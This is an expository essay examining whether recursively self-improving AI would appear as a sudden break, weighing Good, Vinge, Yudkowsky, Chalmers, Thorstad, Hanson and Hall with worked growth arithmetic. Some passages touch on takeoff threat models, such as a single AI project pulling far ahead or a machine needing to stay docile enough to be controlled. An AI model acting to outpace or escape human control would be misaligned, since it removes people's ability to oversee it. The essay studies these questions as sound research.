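# Whether self-improving AI would seem like a break to the civilisation that builds it

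## What the question asks

Self-improving AI is artificial intelligence that helps to make better AI, which then helps more, a loop also called recursive self-improvement. Since the 1950s some mathematicians, computer scientists and novelists have argued that this loop will carry machines from about human ability to far beyond it. Many of them expect people to experience this as a sudden break, which they call the Singularity. Sceptics say the ability of a single person is the wrong starting point, because the machines will arrive in a civilisation that has writing, firms, states and science, and that has been improving its own abilities for thousands of years. They think intuitions about a single mind may be a poor guide to what such a civilisation would find sudden.

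The definition covers even a loop in which people still do nearly all the work. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% quicker to use when its own staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. The firm saves 0.05% of its time, so its next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast. Nobody would notice this feedback loop. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which a system's own actions drive most of its further improvement. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes the strong form of the loop, in which an AI that has upgraded itself is better able to find the next upgrade. If the pace of these upgrades keeps rising, an explosion may follow.

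### Good's argument and Vinge's claim

Most later writers start from an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay that many of them date to 1965, opened by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In the central passage, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good defines this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Good argues that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

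Good had held the view for some years. In a passage from a 1959 report, reproduced on the quotation page *Irving John Good*, he wrote that once people set a good enough machine to design a better one, an explosion "will clearly occur". Neither passage gives a speed, and Good's reasoning is consistent with either a slow or a fast explosion. How the explosion would look depends heavily on the generation time, which is the time needed for one round of AI improving AI. Ten generations would take thirty years, most of a working life, if each took three years, but only ten weeks if each took a week.

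Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, added claims about how fast the change would happen and how it would look to humans. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage, including its proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and then argued by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such trials at much higher speeds would differ from humans roughly as much as humans differ from the lower animals. He wrote that "from the human point of view" the change would sweep aside every earlier rule, "perhaps in the blink of an eye".

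The "perhaps" is part of Vinge's claim, as is much else that people leave out when they repeat the phrase. He expected warning signs, with automation taking over higher and higher-level jobs, radical ideas spreading faster, and the Singularity itself becoming a commonplace topic. He thought it might still come as a great surprise, and that the event setting it off would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", whom he imagined protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. He said he had only analogies to offer for what the world would be like a month or a day later. His claim about how things would look to humans therefore rests on a comparison between species, not on measurement. That is no great fault in a 1993 essay, but someone with a better comparison could challenge the claim.

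Writers now use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and they disagree about what counts as a quick one. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry last edited in 2024, calls a takeoff "soft" if it lasts years or decades. Bostrom's scale, as summarised in *Superintelligence 6*, runs from slow (decades or centuries) through moderate (months or years) to fast (minutes to days). A five-year takeoff is therefore soft by the entry's definition but moderate on Bostrom's scale.

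### Four meanings of "discontinuous"

Much of the dispute is over the word "discontinuous", which people use to mean at least four different things. Three of them are shapes of a curve, which this table illustrates with a hypothetical score for machine ability. In the first two rows, the score rises by 10 points a year until year 3. The last row follows a different rule.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
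|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 230 | 240 | 250 | 260 |
| Change of pace | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 160 | 190 | 220 | 250 |
| Singular growth | 105 | 120 | 140 | 168 | 210 | 280 | 420 | 840 |

A jump is a gain in one step that would have taken many years on the earlier trend. In the top row, the score rises by 100 points between years 3 and 4, which is ten years' worth at the old pace, and then the old pace resumes. The figure of ten assumes a linear trend. If the first four numbers are instead read as compound growth of about 9% a year, the jump is worth six and a half years.

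With a change of pace, the yearly gain rises from 10 points to 30 and stays there, but the level never jumps. By year 7 the two rows are only 10 points apart, so an observer who has only the first and last figures cannot tell which history took place.

Singular growth reaches infinity, in the model, at a finite date. Each score in the bottom row is 840 divided by the number of years left until year 8. The first doubling, from 105 to 210, takes four years, the next takes two, and the one after that takes one. Growth whose doublings keep getting shorter is called super-exponential, and singular growth is the extreme case. A day before year 8 the score is 306,600, and at year 8 the formula is undefined. Before then, the rule never changes and the curve is smooth and unbroken, though its steepness increases without limit as year 8 approaches.

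Hardly anyone expects a real machine to reach infinity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a 2008 passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than most to spread the idea of a sudden takeoff. He wrote that he was not claiming growth would literally reach infinity in finite time, only that it would be odd for the old exponential growth to continue once the improving computers were doing the research. Everitt and colleagues also use "singularity" loosely, for a point where our models break down.

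In the fourth meaning, a change is discontinuous if nobody saw it coming. This meaning has no row in the table because it concerns forecasts. The curve can have any shape, since engineers can announce a jump years ahead and smooth growth can catch a whole profession unprepared. A change that observers experience as a break, whatever the underlying curve does, is best called an apparent discontinuity, and Vinge predicts one in his sentence about the human point of view.

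Writers distinguish between these meanings in different ways. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* counts a step in either capability or its rate of change as discontinuous, but describes a single hyperbolic curve (the shape of the bottom row) as "continuous, but fast". A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, explains continuous takeoff partly in terms of expectations, saying that each GPT model improved on the one before it by a significant but not completely surprising amount, given the increase in scale. This explanation combines the shape of the curve with what observers expect. The two often go together, but a reader who wants to know whether AI would *seem* like a break has to distinguish them.

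Some people whose views are called discontinuous dislike the word. In mathematics, a discontinuous function skips values, as if a child were 120 centimetres tall on Monday and 130 on Tuesday without having been 125 in between. Nate Soares, an AI risk researcher who expects sudden trouble, finds that people usually attach the label to misreadings of his view. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* reports a conversation in which he said instead that people will try to build AI in different ways, each with its own curve, and that some of those curves will be "very, very steep early on". His position therefore allows for AI passing through every intermediate level. To challenge it, a critic would need evidence about how long AI spends at those levels and whether anyone can do anything useful with it there.

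Steepness also depends on what one measures. Everitt and colleagues report the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that growth which looks exponential on one measure of intelligence may look ordinary on another. The sequence 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 grows exponentially, but the number of zeros rises by only one each time. Conversely, *takes on takeoff* points out that continuous changes in inputs, such as computing power or investment, can produce sudden jumps in some result further downstream. For example, a program that must get a hundred independent steps right in a row finishes about one job in 38,000 if each step is 90% reliable, and more than one in three if each is 99% reliable. An engineer who tracks errors per step sees a useful tenfold improvement, while a customer sees a product that did not work and now sometimes does.

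### Compared with what, and seen by whom

The meaning of the question depends mostly on two choices, one of which is the baseline. Good's definition compares the machine with "any man however clever", that is, with one person at a time. But it takes thousands of people to design a modern computer chip, and their firms depend on other firms, on universities and on several centuries of written science. A machine could beat each of those engineers at every task and still be, for a while, one more contributor to a much larger industry. That period might be short if the machine were also easy to copy. Bostrom's picture of the takeoff includes both baselines. *Superintelligence 6* describes a curve that passes the level of a human being, then the crossover, and only later the level at which a single system is as capable as all of human civilisation. The choice of baseline determines whether a reader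 dates the momentous event to the first of these points or the last.

Some writers doubt that the lower mark means much. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call it "unclear what we even mean by 'human scale'", since human intelligence is already a collective property. They have in mind writing, law and bureaucracy, and bodies such as corporations and states, which act in ways that no individual member fully controls. The change can still look abrupt against this larger baseline. Evans and colleagues describe a current "step-change" in computational intelligence, and earlier "intelligence explosions" that came from new forms of social organisation. The collective view also appears in the Singularity tradition. One of the routes Vinge listed was a large computer network that might "wake up", together with its users, as a superhuman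 entity.

The question also requires choosing an observer. A laboratory insider, a member of the public and a historian writing two centuries later can all have the facts right and still disagree about whether there was a break. The physicists of the Manhattan Project worked for years towards a bomb that most of the world first heard of on a single day in August 1945. Distance in time matters too, because what a historian sees as a break may have lasted someone's entire life and felt to them like change at an ordinary speed. World output over the last 10,000 years fits one hyperbolic trend, according to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, yet on a scale of millennia the Industrial Revolution seems to come out of nowhere.

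Economic statistics can divide observers in the same way. A common test for a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI could develop slowly and still fail this test if the part of the economy it drives stays small until just before it becomes transformative. As a rough illustration, suppose AI accounts for 0.1 units of output and doubles every year, while everything else produces a constant 100. After five years total output has grown by about 3%, which could easily be attributed to other causes. In the tenth year alone it grows by about a third. People in the AI industry have seen the same doubling ten times in a row and may find it unremarkable, while people who follow the national accounts have noticed nothing for most of a decade and then see the fastest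 growth on record. Vinge, however, thought that even the researchers might be surprised, and the arithmetic doesn't rule that out.

Once the baseline and observer are fixed, there are three positions. Writers who follow Good and Vinge hold that once machines do the designing, progress will move faster than people can react, and they will experience it as a sudden break. Others hold that civilisation is itself a self-improving system and has been for millennia. On this view, AI would join a process already under way, and what looks like a break compared with one mind might not look like one to a society of firms, states and sciences. Gradualists accept that growth may become extremely fast, but hold that weaker versions of powerful AI will visibly change the world before the strongest arrive.

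## The case that it would seem a sudden break

Good went from a machine that can design machines to an intelligence explosion in one step. He did not say how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long it would take to build. Later writers have tried to fill these gaps, and their claims together make a stronger argument than any one of them gives in a single place:

1. AI will become at least as good at AI research as the people who now do it.
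2. It will be able to improve the machinery it thinks with, which human researchers have never managed to do for themselves.
3. Each improvement will help it to find the next, and the gains will stay large enough to carry it far beyond human ability.
4. Each round of improvement will take less time than people and governments need to understand what is happening and respond.
5. The rest of civilisation, though also improving, will not keep pace.
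6. Therefore people will experience the change as a sudden break.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough for an intelligence explosion, but the case for a sudden break also needs a claim about speed. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defends similar premises: people will build human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any human will follow, and this will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. War, lack of interest or a deliberate halt could prevent this. Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step. He thinks "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps, but his argument does not depend on it, and decades would be long enough for a person to have a whole career between one step and the next.

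### What recursion adds

Better technology has always helped people make better technology, so feedback alone does not set AI apart. In his 2008 essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky tried to identify which kinds of feedback look abrupt. In a cascade, one development leads to a different one. Farming led to regular trade, then records of debts, then writing, while its surpluses let some people spend their lives on one subject. Yudkowsky suspects that this specialisation did more for the growth of knowledge than farming's hundredfold increase in population. A cycle feeds a process's output back into it, as when neutrons in a nuclear pile release more neutrons. A tiny change in the average return can decide whether the process dies out or keeps growing. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve. His example is calculus, which also illustrates a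 limit, since nobody can repeat Newton's step to get a calculus twice as powerful.

An AI would meet the same limit, because it cannot make the same improvement to a line of code twice. Yudkowsky therefore expects an uneven rise, with a discontinuity when AI can do AI theory. A reader commenting on the essay objected that Robin Hanson, the economist Yudkowsky was debating, would not have disputed anything the nuclear example established. The objection is fair, because Yudkowsky offers no calculation for AI research comparable to the one physicists could make of when a pile's chain reaction would sustain itself.

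Yudkowsky's stronger claim, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), is that farming, science and computers all brought compounding gains, but nobody could use those gains to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms for thinking. A physicist today has far better instruments and theories than Newton had, but much the same kind of brain. An AI could move to more processors or rewrite its own software, and then use its improved mind for the next round of research. He therefore expects AI to improve much faster than humans ever have.

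The time between rounds of self-improvement matters as much as the gain from each. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1% an hour, which grows to more than 6,300 times the original sum if the returns are reinvested all year. By the same reasoning, an AI would start with changes to its own code, rent computing power where that helped, and put off anything that required a new chip factory.

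Even so, Yudkowsky writes that the period before superintelligence might last months or years, or days or seconds, and he is very unsure what signs of competence the AI would show in the meantime. He suggests comparing the speed with human reaction times, which are weeks or months for governments and bureaucracies and seconds or minutes for individuals. An explosion that took five years would give governments time to react dozens of times, so premise 4 could be false even if the first three premises were true.

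He also expects a break because, he argues, a self-improving mind will either stall because it is not good enough to find worthwhile improvements, or get past that point and improve rapidly. Few minds should improve slowly and steadily for long. But this prediction applies to a mind that improves itself without outside help. A system that does part of the research while thousands of engineers do the rest can improve steadily for years, because people supply whatever it lacks.

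### How much each improvement returns

Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the first AI is 10% more intelligent than its builders, and each later generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the builders. Chalmers also describes how the thesis might fail, with the gain falling from 10% to 5%, then to 2.5%, and so on. No machine in that series is more than about 21% more intelligent than the builders. Both series start with the same 10% gain, so someone who saw only the first generation could not tell which one had begun.

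Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system, over perhaps a hundred generations, rather than always. He also does not need intelligence to be a single quantity. Greater programming ability might, for instance, lead to still greater programming ability and raise scientific ability with it. But he admits that the argument can work on one measure of intelligence and fail on another, much as Toby Walsh objected. He therefore asks for a measure that fits our intuitive idea of intelligence.

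The thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Chalmers bases his claim about speed on a separate assumption, that advanced AI will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

In a 2012 reply to commentators on his paper, Chalmers describes a good test of this reasoning, which came from a teacher in one of his audiences. The test replaces the ultraintelligent machine with a "superteacher", who teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so the superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, but few people expect one. Chalmers suggests that the capacity of the pupils' brains may limit the gains, whereas an AI designer might not face that limit. This answer is reasonable, and it shows how much the argument depends on premise 2. Good's form of argument is therefore not enough without evidence about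 returns.

Yudkowsky looks for such evidence in biology. He sees no sign that each improvement to our ancestors' brains took evolution longer than the last. He also thinks minds could be much more capable than ours, since most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He would find it odd if designing minds suddenly became much harder just past the human level. This counts against a ceiling at the human level, but it does not show how long the next improvement would take.

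Bostrom treats the same question as a ratio, which the philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), sets out as follows:

**Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving AI, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort required for one more unit of intelligence. Once AI does the designing, a more intelligent AI supplies more effort. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential and may be quite slow. Bostrom gets singular growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. An AI that is twice as intelligent then applies twice the effort to a problem half as hard, and improves four times as fast. On Bostrom's figures, as Thorstad reports them, the first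 doubling takes 7.5 months. Just before the end of month 18, the AI is a thousand times as intelligent as at the start, and at 18 months the formula gives infinity.

### Why civilisation might not keep up

Yudkowsky argues that civilisation is a much weaker competitor to a self-improving AI than its size suggests. He is replying to a view that he thinks is roughly Hanson's, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. On this view, an economy of more than seven billion people would contribute more to AI research than any single AI contributed to itself for some time after human-level AI arrives. Even a fast-improving machine might then make little difference, because it would do only a small part of the world's research.

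Yudkowsky argues that civilisation achieves less than a crude count of its computing power would suggest. Seven billion brains, each with about 10¹⁴ synapses firing perhaps a hundred times a second, perform roughly 10²⁶ operations per second. But most people are not scientists, and most scientists do not work on AI. Those who do have to sleep, deal with bureaucracy and explain their ideas in words, which each listener has to turn back into ideas. Every newcomer spends years in school learning what other people already know, whereas an AI project could copy its best researcher. Neurons can perform at most about a hundred steps in sequence each second, while processors can perform billions. The mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of roughly ordinary size, so 10²⁶ operations per second ought to be enough for seven billion von Neumanns who could share thoughts directly, and civilisation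 plainly achieves less than they would.

After these subtractions, Yudkowsky suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as civilisation effectively applies to the relevant problems. He puts no figure on most of the losses. If one person in 100,000 worked on improving AI for a quarter of the hours in a year, that would reduce 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁰. The other losses might reduce it by a further factor of ten or a million. He also measures civilisation by its processing power, which leaves out its accumulated books, tools and institutions.

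Yudkowsky's most concrete example is an online chess match in 1999 between Garry Kasparov and a "World Team". More than fifty thousand people took part at least once, and about five thousand voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky argues that a team of AIs could have copied the skill of its best player to all the others. But he also says that the team played far better than its best members could have alone. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the evidence substantially. The match suggests that people pool their abilities inefficiently, but it also shows that they gain a great deal by doing so.

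Hanson usually argues by asking why AIs would escape the obstacles that people face. For example, he asks why AIs could spend all their time on AI research when people cannot, because they have to support themselves. Yudkowsky answers that an AI could support itself with a small share of its computing power. But many equally good AIs competing for the same work would drive down the pay, so his answer works best if one AI is well ahead of the others, as he expects.

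Chalmers answers Hanson by comparing speed rather than efficiency. Hanson had argued that human intelligence is already growing through culture and the Flynn effect, a rise in average IQ scores of about three points a decade. Chalmers points out that the Flynn effect would add only 90 points in 300 years. He grants that culture is more powerful, but by Hanson's own account culture took about 100,000 years to produce a gain comparable to the difference between a mouse and a human. If AI made a gain of that size in decades, it would stand out even in a civilisation that was already improving, unless that improvement had also sped up enormously.

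### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad criticises premise 3 but not premises 1 and 2. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and he accepts that AI may have better memory and learn faster than people. He objects that advocates expect AI to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people without giving strong enough evidence.

Chalmers's main evidence is a comparison between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person. He says a relatively small difference in design ability separated someone who could design a computer from someone who could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the early years of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but much worse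 at designing intelligent systems, and that it isn't clear Turing's systems could design anything. If they couldn't, the example does not include even one full cycle of self-improvement.

These objections succeed, and Chalmers had already partly conceded them. In his 2012 reply he admitted that he had no conclusive argument that AI far beyond human level was possible. He said his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis and the structure of the space of possible minds, and he was disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on that thesis.

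Thorstad accepts that several of the developments Bostrom expects are plausible, including better brain emulations, larger stores of knowledge and more hardware, but he sees no reason to think they would sustain an intelligence explosion. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, or that AI might become able to apply its general reasoning to itself. Thorstad thinks these suggestions restate the hope behind the hypothesis. An insight that produced superintelligence would cause a break, but Bostrom has to show that such an insight is likely.

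Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance, which he defines as effort per unit gained, comes from computer hardware. He supposes that roughly constant effort has doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months. Thorstad answers that the research effort needed for each hardware doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and concludes that recalcitrance was rising. The eighteenfold rise alone does not show this, because later doublings added far more transistors. Doubling every two years over that period multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, so a doubling that began in 2014 would add three million times as many as one that began in 1971, and the effort per transistor fell enormously.

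Thorstad therefore has to rely on his other point, that intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence because the Elo rating scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in the odds. Still, Thorstad is right to ask advocates for a measure of intelligence on which their claims hold, and for evidence that gains on it would carry over to the ability to design AI.

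Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because people find the easy ones first. Drug approvals per billion dollars of research, for example, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He thinks the difficulty lies mainly in the problems, so AI researchers would face it too. Yudkowsky had similarly noticed that science does not seem to speed up much as the number of scientists grows. He mostly blames human institutions, while admitting that sociology is not his field. He also accepts that if the problems are getting harder, or scientists have to solve them one after another, extra AIs would help little more than extra people do. The slow progress might therefore mean that civilisation is inefficient, which would support premise 5, or that AI will face the same difficulty, which would weaken premise 3.

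An explosion could still happen even if the problems get harder. If each doubling of ability takes 50% more work than the one before but also doubles the rate of work, the doublings still come faster and faster. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion already allow for falling research productivity. Premise 3 could therefore still be true, though it is unproven.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks bears more directly on premise 4. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole process can go at most ten times as fast. New chip factories and power supplies take time to build, which is a serious obstacle to a thousandfold gain overnight. But people could experience a break with a much smaller gain, since a tenfold speed-up would fit thirty years of AI research into three. Chalmers similarly argues that even if diminishing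 returns meant intelligence rose only a little, a large increase in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion.

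## The case that civilisation is already the self-improving system

Sceptics accept much of Good's reasoning but think the process he described began long before AI. What a person can design depends mostly on what other people have already worked out, written down and built. Writing, law, bureaucracy and the firm each let groups of people do more and made further improvements easier. A state that keeps written records can run schools, the schools train engineers, and the engineers build printing presses and computers that extend the records. Civilisation is therefore already an intelligent system that improves its own intelligence, and AI is one of its products. People will use AI to make better AI, much as they used computers to design better computers.

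It is fairly easy to show that such a loop exists, but harder to infer from it what people will experience, because a loop can run at one speed for millennia and then change speed.

### Abilities that no individual has

Evans and colleagues argue that none of the earlier "intelligence explosions" came from an upgrade to individual brains. Language enabled cumulative culture, in which knowledge builds up over generations without anyone having to rediscover all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then allowed institutions to coordinate over longer periods than any member could. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who ran a system of grain accounts without understanding what it did for the wider economy. They conclude that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". The example helps explain why they find "human scale" unclear. A scribe with his tablets, training and colleagues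 could do far more than the same man without them, and we can't determine from his brain which of the two should count as the human level.

The example proves less than it seems to. Accounts let the scribe track a city's grain better than he could in his head, but only people could design a better system of accounts, and self-improvement depends on that ability. The claim about brains also needs qualifying, since our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years. Evans and colleagues point out that primate intelligence rose with the size of social groups, but even if group life was the cause, larger brains were part of the result.

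*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, matches three ways AI could improve itself to three ways humans have improved themselves. "Genetic" improvement changes the design itself, which means DNA in humans and code or chips in AI. "Memetic" improvement adds to the stock of reusable knowledge, such as textbooks, proofs and software. "Cooperative" improvement comes from division of labour, which frees up resources that the group can reinvest. The paper's example is that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive, even with every earlier scientific text to hand.

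They say most human progress in recent history came from knowledge and cooperation, because genetic evolution is so slow. This supports the sceptics, since both processes are already under way and AI can join them. But an AI's code can be changed quickly and precisely, so redesign could matter much more for AI than genetic change has for humans since our species appeared. Yudkowsky bases his case on this difference.

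Some writers go further and treat firms and states as artificial agents. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argues that a corporation meets a standard textbook definition of an intelligent agent because it solves problems and decides how best to reach its goals (Kuipers, 2012, in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*). He thinks that the risk of a Singularity is very small, but that few people recognise how long they have shared the planet with another kind of artificial creature.

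In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) extends the idea to modern states. He argues that they differ from ancient Rome in that people can reproduce the model in very different places. Denmark and South Korea, for example, are both prosperous but have little else in common. He credits modern states and corporations with helping to end millennia of near-stagnant growth and to more than double life expectancy, a change he calls "the First Singularity". States and corporations then built the computers and the AI. The statistician Cosma Shalizi had made a similar claim in a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), which he introduced as a "semi-crank pet notion". He says that the Singularity was the Industrial Revolution, that it was over by the end of 1918, and that it left behind vast "inhuman" systems for processing information, namely markets and bureaucracies.

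Whether a firm has a mind makes little difference to the sceptical argument. Shalizi denies that markets and bureaucracies are intelligent in the way people are, and Runciman notes that a thermostat can act without knowing anything. The argument needs only the weaker claim that organisations do design work that no individual could do and get better at it, which is plainly true of a company that makes computer chips.

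### Tools that improve tools

Tim Tyler argues in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* that an intelligence explosion doesn't have to begin with an ultraintelligent machine, as Good's does. It needs only an intelligent system that can change its own algorithm, and he thinks people and their machines together already form one. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers. When Tyler began programming, he wrote machine code for a computer with 32K of memory and spent much of his time saving space. Software now does that work, and also finds errors and rearranges code. He expects machines to keep taking over programming tasks one at a time.

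Tyler also thinks progress would not suddenly speed up once the last slow humans left the loop, because machines would by then be writing most of the code and people would be withdrawing gradually, through increasingly rare code reviews. Suppose the machines need one day for each round of improvement and the human review takes ten weeks. That allows about five rounds a year. Cutting the review to a week allows about 45, cutting it to a day allows about 180, and dropping it allows 365. The last step only doubles the pace, so Tyler is right about the moment when people leave. But the pace has risen about seventyfold overall, through a series of management decisions that might each look unremarkable. How sudden the rise seemed would depend on how quickly the reviewers came to trust the machines, which Tyler does not estimate.

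Hanson instead doubts that one small part of civilisation could run the loop alone and leave the rest behind. He and Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in 2008, collected with later material in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson says that one type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other, and that these relations can form circles. When the circles are short and the aid is strong, a set of tools can improve very quickly. Such bursts usually run out, and Hanson counts no more than three that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. His opening example is an imaginary firm, UberTool, which plans to keep its improvements to itself, go round the circle until its costs are far below everyone else's, and then take over most industries. He asks what it would take to persuade an investor that the firm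 had even a tiny chance.

The closest real case Hanson knows is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could form a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and email. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving them. Hanson says in *Friendly Teams*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that a few more key insights would not have helped the team much, and he doubts that even a trip forward in time to see modern software would have. Most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

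Engelbart's failure is a single case with several possible explanations. One reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that the team lacked business sense, and that success also required marketing, timing and luck. Yudkowsky's more important reply was that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse may help an engineer edit a document faster, but the engineer still has to think of the next invention. If the tool could do that thinking, its output would feed back much more directly into the next round of invention. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs would gain more from earlier successes than teams of people with tools do. Engelbart's failure cannot settle the disagreement, because none of his tools did research.

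Hanson returned to the subject in 2010 with a parody, "Is the City-ularity Near?" One estimate put the land in and around New York at $28 trillion in 2006, and it is valuable mainly because of how the people on it are organised. In the parody, some very clever people discover a deep mathematical theory of cities, use it to design a far better city, sell the land for trillions, pay for better theories, and eventually conquer the world. Nobody worries about this, Hanson says, because cities work well through "getting lots of details right". He thinks minds are the same, with so many interdependent parts that nobody could know enough to redesign one all at once.

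The recent history of AI partly supports his view. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, mostly through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. But at that rate, it would fall about 59,000-fold in a decade. Progress made entirely of small changes can therefore be very fast, particularly if researchers can test thousands of them at once on copies of a system, which no planner can do with New York.

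Hanson's objection was also narrower than it may appear. He found it hardest to believe that an AI could go from much less intelligent than people to much more intelligent in under a week, perhaps doubling its ability every hour, which would leave other teams no time to react. He did not argue that the economy as a whole could never speed up dramatically. He noted that competitors in farming and industry had stayed closer together than those in earlier transitions, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily. If that continued, it would be hard for one AI project to stay far ahead, but all of them might still advance quickly together.

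### One AI and thirty thousand researchers

The engineer J. Storrs Hall quantified the sceptical argument in 2009, in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*. He assumes that about 1% of Americans are scientists or engineers and that 1% of those, roughly 30,000 people, work in fields related to cognitive science. He then supposes that together they improve AI at the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, which in his figures is a growth rate of about 0.6 a year. Each researcher contributes one thirty-thousandth of that, or 0.00002.

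A single human-level AI does the work of one researcher. If it spent all its time improving itself, it would improve by 0.002% a year. Hall concludes that it would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware. Building its own chips would not help, because the chip companies would be improving too. He says the conclusion holds even if only 1% as many researchers can sustain the trend, because the AI would then improve by 0.2% a year, still far slower than the market.

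The result is very different if many copies of the AI can run at once. This table keeps Hall's figure of 0.00002 per researcher and changes only the number of copies, which stays constant in each case.

| Human-level copies | Growth rate per year, compounded continuously | Time for ability to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 35,000 years |
| 30,000 | 0.6 | 14 months |
| 3 million | 60 | 4 days |

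The whole difference between the top and bottom rows comes from copying the AI, not from making it more intelligent. Yudkowsky also counted copying among AI's advantages over civilisation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more and faster chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, computing power that could run 30,000 copies of an AI would grow enough in two years to run 3 million.

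The four-day doubling time is not a serious forecast, because it assumes that a hundred times as many researchers would make progress a hundred times as fast. Many of them would duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiments. If they made progress only ten times as fast, ability would double every six weeks. Even on that more cautious assumption, copying weakens Hall's argument, because nobody would run just one AI if they could easily run many copies.

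Hall himself considers a version of this, in what he calls a fanciful example where all 30,000 researchers resign in favour of 30,000 copies of an AI and use their salaries to rent servers. Hardware improves at the rate of 0.6, and he assumes that software adds another 0.6. Together these multiply the workforce by about 3.3 each year, from 30,000 human equivalents to roughly five billion in a decade. He calls this an upper bound and expects slower growth in practice, because the slowest part of any system holds back the rest and most technologies level off.

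But the growth rate in his example stays at 1.2 while the workforce grows more than 160,000-fold. If each researcher added 0.00002 to the rate, five billion of them would produce a rate of 100,000 a year. Hall's figure is an upper bound only if the extra researchers do no more than keep the pace steady. There is some precedent for this. Thorstad noted that chips kept doubling at about the same pace while the research behind each doubling rose eighteenfold, but that rise took more than forty years and was far smaller than the one Hall imagines. His calculation gives a good reason not to expect a break when the first human-level AI appears, but a much weaker reason to rule one out a few years later. Most people would also find the addition of five billion researchers in a decade extraordinary in itself.

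### Whether the loop would keep its pace

Some people tell Yudkowsky that humanity is already going through an intelligence explosion. He replies that farming and science never let people rewrite their own brains, so anyone who expects AI to follow the same course has to argue for it. He is right that describing both processes the same way doesn't show that they move at the same speed. A savings account that pays 2% a year and one that pays 200% both earn compound interest, but they grow at very different rates.

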